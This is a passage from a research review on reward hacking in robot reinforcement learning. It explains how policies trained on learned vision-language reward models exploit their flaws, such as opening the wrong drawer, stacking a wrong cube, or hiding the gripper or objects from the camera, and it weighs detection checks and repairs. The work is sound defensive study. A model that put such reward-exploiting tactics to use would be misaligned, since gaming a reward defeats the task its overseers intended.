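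In the flagged setup, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% of rollouts to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two setups, training on Robometer eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. With the same reward model, task and algorithm, the policy was nearly useless or good depending on how the cubes were arranged.

The team also tested how well the formula predicted the size of the changes, using a simpler kind of training that leaves the network unchanged and only learns which of 24 fixed noise sequences to start from. For the drawer task, the tilt formula gives the best choice exactly, apart from estimation error. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The researchers set each tilt strength to match the reward gain that training had reached, so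 the predictions weren't pure forecasts.

Some of these runs optimized the reward much harder, which exposed the flaw. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 of 64 rollouts to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Tracking the success rate would have revealed that policy's failure at once, but the same flaw in the reward stays hidden under milder training.

### A check on the policy's own failures

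The forecasts suggest a test that anyone can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the task, in 120 to 512 rollouts.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all of them with the reward model under consideration.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average of the rollouts they can replace. If theirs is higher, expect training to make them more common.

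Luo and colleagues applied it to nine studies, and it was correct for all of them. Two of the studies used a re-rendered reward, a proposed repair. These are the other seven.

| Study | Wrong-object failures score | Rollouts they replace score | Wrong-object rate | Predicted before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% | No |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% | Yes |
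| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% | Yes |
| Drawer, previously trained policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% | No |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% | Yes |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% | Yes |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% | Yes |

The check needs a few hundred videos, far fewer than the 5,040 rollouts of a training run, and on a real robot a person can label them by hand. When the team scored the starting policy's hardware trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10, so the check would have flagged the reward on real video too.

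Its weak point is the fourth step, where someone has to decide which rollouts a wrong-object failure can replace. That choice affects the conclusion. In the first drawer study, comparing wrong-object failures with successes alone (0.61 against 0.64) would have made the reward look safe. In the second stacking study, comparing them with all rollouts (0.52 against 0.34) would have raised a false alarm. The researchers settled the question for stacking by swapping the cubes and finding that the policy kept to the same position. A user with a new task would need a similar experiment, and might not think of it.

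The check also covers only failures that the team has defined in advance, such as wrong-object failures. An exploit that nobody has thought of would go unnoticed in the "other" category. The check can miss rare failures too, because if one occurs in one of every 1,000 rollouts of the starting policy, 512 rollouts have a 60% chance of containing none, which leaves no score to compare. And because the check uses averages, it can miss a few very high scores that strong training would exploit, as in the example with the 10% failure.

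The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and from one hardware task. In every task, the starting policy already acted on the wrong object in 14% to 20% of simulated rollouts. The stacking policy had learned this error from its demonstrations. The high starting rate makes the effect easy to measure, but if a policy started at 1%, training would have less of this error to amplify, at least at first. The drawer layout also makes the error more likely because the upper drawer is already partly open. The check was right in all nine cases, a strong record for one that takes so little effort, but it has not been tested on other kinds of failure, such as a fake grasp or a drawer opened too roughly.

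### What robotics had not measured

A month before these results appeared, Wan and colleagues surveyed the field and found tests of rewards under optimization "largely undeveloped" in robotics. Researchers reported how well their own reward models resisted hacking, but there was no shared benchmark. None of the accuracy figures or policy improvements in the survey came from rollouts produced by searching for the reward's mistakes.

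Wan and colleagues point out that training also undermines a reward's calibration. An error margin estimated on held-out rollouts holds only for later rollouts from the same source, and training changes the source.

They propose nine measurements. Six concern scores that people use to select data or rank policies, such as the number of rollouts behind each figure, separate rates for false positives and false negatives, and the model's error on an unfamiliar robot. The remaining three are for scores that a policy trains on:

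- **Transfer of the gain.** Score the first and last versions of the policy with the reward it trained on, and again with a panel of reward models it never trained on. Divide the panel's gain by the training reward's gain. A result near 1 means the panel confirms the improvement, and a result near 0 or below means it doesn't.
- **Error over training.** Measure the reward's error on rollouts from the first version of the policy and from the last, with the same labeling method.
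- **False positives under search.** Look deliberately for failures that the reward accepts.

The panel is appealing because it needs no human labels, only a second set of models. The drawer results suggest that it can fail when the models miss the same kind of failure. RoboReward-8B gave the starting policy's successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95, and its other failures about 0.72. If those averages held after training, the policies trained on Robometer would raise RoboReward's score from 0.79 to about 0.84, and those trained on measured completion would raise it to about 0.83. A panel of RoboReward alone would therefore score the Robometer policies slightly higher, even though they open the wrong drawer.

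Measuring the error over the course of training would work better here. The recipe's success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and about 2% of other failures. At those rates, it would wrongly accept 17% of the starting policy's failures and 32% of the failures after Robometer training. This near doubling would be easy to detect, but only with true labels for rollouts from the start and end of training, which could come from a simulator or a person watching the videos.

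## Whether the exploits can be closed

An engineer who knows that a reward has a flaw can keep correcting it while the policy practices, so that each new exploit becomes a training example, or repair it once, freeze it and then train the policy on it. Continuous correction makes sense if nobody can list the exploits in advance, but a person or an automated system has to supply corrections throughout training. A one-time repair takes the same effort however long training lasts, but the policy then has thousands of attempts in which to find any exploit the repair missed.

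### The policy's own images as counterexamples

A classifier, which rewards the policy with the logarithm of its estimated probability of success, is the easiest learned reward to correct. Its weakness is the images of unfinished work that it trains on. If they come from an arm moving at random, they probably don't include an upper drawer pulled wide open, so the classifier's score for such an image is little better than a guess.

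Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, took the images of the unfinished task from the policy itself. Their method, VICE, alternates between training the policy on the current reward and training the classifier to separate the user's success images from the images the policy has just produced. If the policy has learned to produce an image that earns an undeserved reward, that image appears many times among the counterexamples, and its score drops before the next round of practice.

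Suppose each update uses 100 success photographs, all showing the middle drawer open, and 100 images from practice, of which 40 show the upper drawer open and 10 show the middle drawer open. The best possible classifier gives each kind of image a probability equal to the fraction of those images that are success photographs. For the open upper drawer, that is 0 out of 40, so its reward falls without limit. For the open middle drawer, it is 100 out of 110, or 0.91, which gives a reward of about −0.1.

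Fu and colleagues compared VICE with the true success signal and with a fixed classifier trained on the same success images and on counterexamples from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five simulated runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer a point through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
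| Crawl to a goal on four legs | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On the pushing task, the only one that involves manipulation, VICE did better than the true success signal. This is probably because the classifier's probability rises as the cylinder nears the goal, while the success signal stays at 0 until the cylinder arrives. VICE also came close to a hand-written reward based on the distances from arm to cylinder and from cylinder to goal, but it needed 10,000 success images for this one task.

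These runs also changed what the policy maximizes. Adding up a score at every step favors a policy that gets near the goal early and stays there. Fu and colleagues instead maximized the probability that success happens at least once during the attempt. If p is the probability of success at this step and P is the probability of success later, the total is p + (1 − p)P. But the formula treats each step as an independent chance, so if the classifier gives a near-miss a probability of 10% and the robot holds that position for 50 steps, the total comes to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The classifier still has to give near-misses a probability close to zero.

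### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

Ten thousand photographs are too many to require for a task like pushing a mug. Singh and colleagues cut the number to 80 per task and compensated by having a person answer questions during training. At fixed intervals, their program takes the images collected since the last question and picks the one with the highest estimated probability of success, and the person answers whether the task is done.

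The usual rule for choosing such questions is to pick the images the classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues got poor results with it. An image with a probability of 0.5 may be informative, but the policy is moving toward images that score 0.99, and only a high-scoring image can be a false positive. The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues suggest that checking the highest-scoring images can reveal exploits quickly. The wrong drawer was open in 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest.

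Singh and colleagues combined the questions with VICE. If the person answers yes, the image joins the success set, and a no changes nothing because the practice images already serve as counterexamples. They also trained the classifier on blended images, such as 70% of a success image mixed with 30% of a practice image and labeled 0.7. This makes the probability rise gradually toward success instead of jumping, so the policy can improve by following the increase.

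On a real seven-jointed Sawyer arm, with only camera images as input, the success rates over 10 trials were:

| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
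| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The person labeled one image in every 250 or 500 that the robot recorded. The fixed classifier failed on every task, so all of the success came from the corrections, though each figure comes from a single trained policy. The simulation experiments included five runs of each method, starting from only 10 success images. On a door-opening task, the combined method succeeded almost every time in all five runs, while VICE alone and asking for labels alone each failed in some runs.

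The shelf task also shows an advantage over an embedding-distance reward. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the success images showed the book in different slots. The robot usually put the book in the nearest one. A single goal photograph would have tied the robot to one slot wherever it started.

The questions remove false positives that a person can recognize in a picture, but not those that look right from the camera's position, like the hand that only appeared to grasp an object in the 2017 experiment, where people also judged the policy's behavior as it learned. The policies trained on these rewards to the end, but for at most 25,000 steps.

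### Successes among the counterexamples

VICE has a problem that grows as the policy improves. In the drawer example, 10 of the 100 practice images showed the middle drawer open, and the classifier trained on them as failures. Once the policy succeeds every time, the practice images and the success photographs show the same thing with opposite labels. A classifier that looked only at the drawer would give both a success probability of 0.5. A large network can fit its training data better by using an irrelevant difference between the two sets, such as the lighting, but it then gives the robot's real successes a low reward.

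Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, measured this in GAIL, an imitation method whose classifier also uses the policy's behavior as counterexamples. They trained a simulated arm to lift a banana-shaped object and tracked the classifier's scores on held-out demonstrations. Those scores fell as the policy learned, while scores on the training demonstrations stayed high, because the classifier was memorizing its training set.

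They proposed treating the practice images as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss from labeling every practice image a failure is then

L(practice) = η · L(successes) + (1 − η) · L(failures)

The classifier should pay only the last term. Nobody knows which practice images are successes, but the demonstrations are successes too, so they can supply an estimate of the first term:

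(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(practice) − η · L(demonstrations)

Suppose half of the practice images are successes, and the classifier correctly gives successes a probability of 0.9 and failures 0.1. Labeling a success as a failure gives a loss of −ln(0.1) = 2.30, and labeling a failure as a failure gives a loss of −ln(0.9) = 0.11, so the practice images average 1.20. Subtracting half of 2.30 leaves 0.05, the loss from the failures alone, so training no longer penalizes the classifier for recognizing the robot's successes. A deep network can memorize the demonstrations so thoroughly that the subtraction gives a negative number, though a real loss cannot be negative, so Xu and Denil set a lower limit near zero.

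With this change, the lifting policy came close to the expert that supplied the demonstrations. The policy trained to stack a red cube on a blue one did far better than GAIL but fell short of the expert. Both results come from five simulated runs. The policies received the objects' positions directly, and only the reward was computed from images.

The method requires the user to choose η. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values led the classifier to label everything a failure, and higher values everything a success. The true share of successes rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and found its value by trying several. A user without a true success signal would have trouble telling which value had worked.

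Xu and Denil used the same mathematics to protect a separate reward model, trained on rollouts labeled with the simulator's true reward. One policy exploited this model by dropping the object it was supposed to lift, and kept earning reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view. Another blocked the camera's view of all the objects on the table. Xu and Denil trained a second classifier to recognize images like those in the reward model's training data, and set the reward to zero for any other image, which happened as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. With this guard, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the stacking policy learned the task.

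Another approach, which needs no second classifier, is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. Xu and Denil tested this on a simulated walker. The policy did better at first than one trained with a single reward model, but it soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable on unfamiliar images.

The guard works against images unlike anything in the training data. It probably wouldn't catch a policy that opens the wrong drawer, because a general reward model has trained on many videos of drawers opening. In that case, the model mistakenly rewards a familiar event that doesn't match the instruction.

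### A person's verdict on every attempt

Robots that start from a pretrained policy now make so few attempts that a person can judge every one. In the *RoboReward* trials, a policy that learned from a person's judgments needed at least 86 of them, little more than the 75 answers Singh and colleagues collected for the bookshelf task. Physical Intelligence's RECAP also relies on human judgments.

A human judge standing beside the robot has depth perception and can walk around the table, so the camera exploits mostly disappear. Wrong-object failures are also easy to recognize. But the judge only gives a yes or no, so the policy gets no credit for partial progress, and a robot that opens both drawers passes unless someone has told the judge to fail it.

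The labor of judging attempts grows with their number. At ten seconds each, the 5,040 rollouts of one simulated drawer run would take 14 hours to judge. Luo and colleagues point out that a learned reward is supposed to remove this labor. Long training runs therefore need either a simulator that supplies the judgments or a reward that stays reliable without them.

### Rewording the instruction

The nut-assembly policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* earned more and more reward without ever succeeding. Its reward came from Qwen3-VL 8B, which received frames of the attempt so far and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one recorded example, the model output 1 well before the nut was on the peg. During the policy's training, the researchers queried the model at every step, so the policy had many chances per attempt to collect a false positive.

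Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the network alone and changes the written instruction. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations and a person's labels for when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into all of its opening portions, so a video of 100 frames becomes 100 clips, most of which end before the task is finished. A second vision-language model then receives the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the reward model got wrong, and writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

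(share of unfinished clips scored 0) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips scored 1)

Because of the small weight, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. A wording that lowers the recognition of real successes by 50 percentage points loses only 0.005, the same as one that adds half a percentage point of false positives. An instruction that makes the model output 0 for everything therefore scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search reaches such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one. For this reason, the search is run ten times for 100 rounds each, and the best result is kept. One search takes 1.5 to 4 hours on a GPU, and the new wording adds no computation during training.

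| Task | False positives, before → after | Successes recognized, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts at the can task, and the rates for clips carry over to whole attempts. With the original instruction, the policy would be rewarded for all 50 successes and 248 failures. With the new one, it would be rewarded for 34 successes and no failures. But the repaired reward also misses successes, including 14 of every 15 successful clips for the square nut.

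The new instructions are more exact. The one for the can requires it to be inside a compartment, with the gripper clear of it and not moving. Some depend on quirks of the scene. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, a detail found only in the simulation. Another describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the network misidentifies the color in the same way.

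The researchers then trained policies on the repaired reward, querying it once at the end of each attempt. On four Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per reward, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40%, and on one task it did nearly as well as the true reward. RoboReward and RoboCLIP produced no useful policies on these tasks. On two Robomimic tasks, the can and the square nut, policies trained on the repaired reward succeeded more often than those trained with the original instruction. The square-nut runs lasted about 1.5 million steps, or roughly 5,000 attempts of 300 steps each. That is as many attempts as in the drawer experiments, and few other repairs have been tested under that much optimization.

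On a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, three training runs with the new wording matched training with the true reward after about 100 attempts, and did about 20% better than training with the original wording. The true reward was a test of the gripper's position, with a height tolerance of 3.5 cm, so a lid held just above the pot would also have passed.

The search can remove only the errors in its clips. Every unfinished clip is the beginning of a successful demonstration, so a false positive rate of zero means that the model no longer predicts success too early in a good attempt. No clip shows a dropped nut or a robot working on the wrong object. If the middle-drawer demonstrations never include a moving upper drawer, nothing steers the search toward an instruction that rules it out. Such an instruction might not help either, because in Luo and colleagues' tests with changed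 instructions, Robometer's score hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named.

Some researchers hope that a model will make fewer mistakes if it reasons in words before it scores, and *SOLE-R1* uses a reward of this kind. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* tested a simple version by having Qwen3-VL write an explanation along with its verdict. On two Meta-World tasks, this produced worse policies than a verdict of 0 or 1 alone. Giving the model a demonstration for comparison also made the policies worse, and a larger model brought no clear gain. Qwen3-VL was not specially trained for this kind of reasoning, so a model that was could do better.

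### Withholding reward from doubtful matches

*RARM* gives no reward when a match score is doubtful. Its network compares two five-frame video clips and outputs how well they match, which it learned from ordinary videos without task labels. For a new task, the user supplies one successful demonstration. The program cuts it into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value equal to its position in the video.

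During practice, the program finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's latest five frames. The reward is 1 if the match is strong enough and the clip is further along than any point the robot has already reached, and 0 otherwise. The required strength comes from comparing the demonstration's clips with one another. For example, a robot that gets 30% of the way through the demonstration, slips back to 20% and recovers to 30% receives no reward for the slip or the recovery. If its next clip looks vaguely like the end of the video, the match is too weak and the reward is still 0. When it reaches 40% with a strong match, the reward is 1.

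This removes two exploits. Waiting near the goal pays nothing, and neither does moving back and forth. The gate also withholds reward from many failures that only resemble progress. The researchers compared the total reward for a failed attempt at folding cloth with the total for a successful one:

| Reward model | Failed attempt's reward as a share of the successful one's |
| --- | --- |
| RARM | 0.50 |
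| VIP | 0.82 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without the gate | about 1.89 |

Without the gate, the failure earned almost twice as much reward as the success. Even with the gate, the failure earned half the reward, and the comparison uses only one pair of videos.

Policies trained on the gated reward did best overall across nine simulated tasks, but they also received the true success signal, so the gate never had to prevent hacking on its own. The gated reward also helped early in training on a real two-armed robot. After 30 training attempts, the policy picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials and handed an object from one arm to the other in 14 of 30, compared with 9 and 5 for policies trained with a plain pass/fail reward. With at most 90 training attempts per task, the policies had little time to expose a flaw in the matching.

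The gate can still let through a reward for the wrong behavior when the match score is high. It measures how closely two clips match, and an arm opening the upper drawer moves much as it would opening the middle one. The gate would block the reward only if the network's features kept enough of the difference between the clips to make the match weak.

### Training on the failures of earlier policies

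Another fix is to add the missing failures to the training data. *RoboReward* created failures by changing instructions, and training on them helped with other artificial failures but not with natural ones. Luo and colleagues recommend a more specific kind of failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object in the scene. A general model trained on such examples would have to learn what "middle" refers to.

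They did not retrain Robometer this way, but they did test a small classifier for the drawer task, trained on 384 labeled rollouts, 91 of them successes. Some rollouts came from earlier policies that had trained against learned rewards, so the data included the results of reward hacking. They then froze the classifier and used its probability of success as the reward to continue training the policy that had previously trained on learned rewards. The changes are in percentage points, each uncertain by about three or four points.

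| Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Small classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Measured completion | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The classifier alone did as well as its product with Robometer, so the large general model added nothing to the small one. The classifier also kept working under harder optimization. In the simpler training that only chooses a noise sequence, the Robometer run ended with 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures in 64 rollouts. From the same starting point, the classifier produced 55 successes and no wrong-object failures.

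This is good evidence that a one-time repair can last, as long as the repair data include the exploit. The repair took several hundred labels for one task on one cabinet, and a stacking classifier in the same work used as many as 2,536. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could supply 384 by watching videos. The classifier would need new labels for each new task, so it loses the main advantage of a general reward model.

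### Putting the other drawer back

Luo and colleagues' other repair needs no labels. They concluded that a wrong-object failure earns its score by moving an object the instruction doesn't name, so they removed that movement from the frames. After each simulated rollout, the program loads the stored simulator state for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores. It puts every unnamed object back where it started, leaves the robot and the named object unchanged, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction.

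If the robot has pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut. On the main starting policy's rollouts, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the 0.27 average for all rollouts, while the average for successes barely changed (0.64 to 0.61). Using the check described earlier, the team therefore predicted, before training, that training would not make these failures more common.

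The next table gives the share of rollouts ending in each outcome after training. The stacking task used a near-red decoy with the target cube in the first position, the arrangement in which Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%.

| Policy | Drawer: successes | Drawer: wrong object | Stacking: successes | Stacking: wrong object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 19% | 20% |
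| Re-rendered with unnamed objects reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 82% | 0% |
| Re-rendered without the reset | 28.3% | 26.0% | 8% | 59% |
| Robometer's score, or 0 if an unnamed object moved | 4.9% | 5.7% | not tested | not tested |

Rendering the frames a second time without the reset did not help, so the reset is what repaired the reward. The simpler rule in the last row, which cancels the reward when another drawer moves by more than 1 mm, failed because the robot nudged another drawer that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

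Two other simple remedies failed. Stopping training earlier only reduced the damage, because wrong-object failures had already risen slightly after 10 of the 40 rounds and kept rising. The team also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but the difference ranked a success above a wrong-object failure only 19% of the time, far worse than chance.

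The repair carried over to the physical cabinet. The three policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often (18.3% against 17.5%). The team ran these trials after the others, so a change in the setup could account for part of the difference.

The reset does nothing about exploits that involve the robot or the named object, such as a gripper that only appears to hold the right cube. It also doesn't punish side effects, so a policy that opens both drawers loses no reward. The share of rollouts in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm, whatever happened to the middle one, rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with measured completion.

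The largest restriction is that the method works only in a simulator. A program can put a simulated drawer back and render earlier frames again, but it can't do this with a real cabinet, so the method can't support practice on a physical robot. And in a simulator that stores the position of every drawer, an engineer can compute the middle drawer's opening directly. Luo and colleagues' policies trained on that measurement matched those trained on the re-rendered reward to within half a percentage point on both outcomes. The re-rendered reward would be more useful for a task such as folding a towel next to a cup, where the cup is easy to put back but a well-folded towel is hard to describe in a formula. Luo and colleagues tested it only on drawers and cubes.
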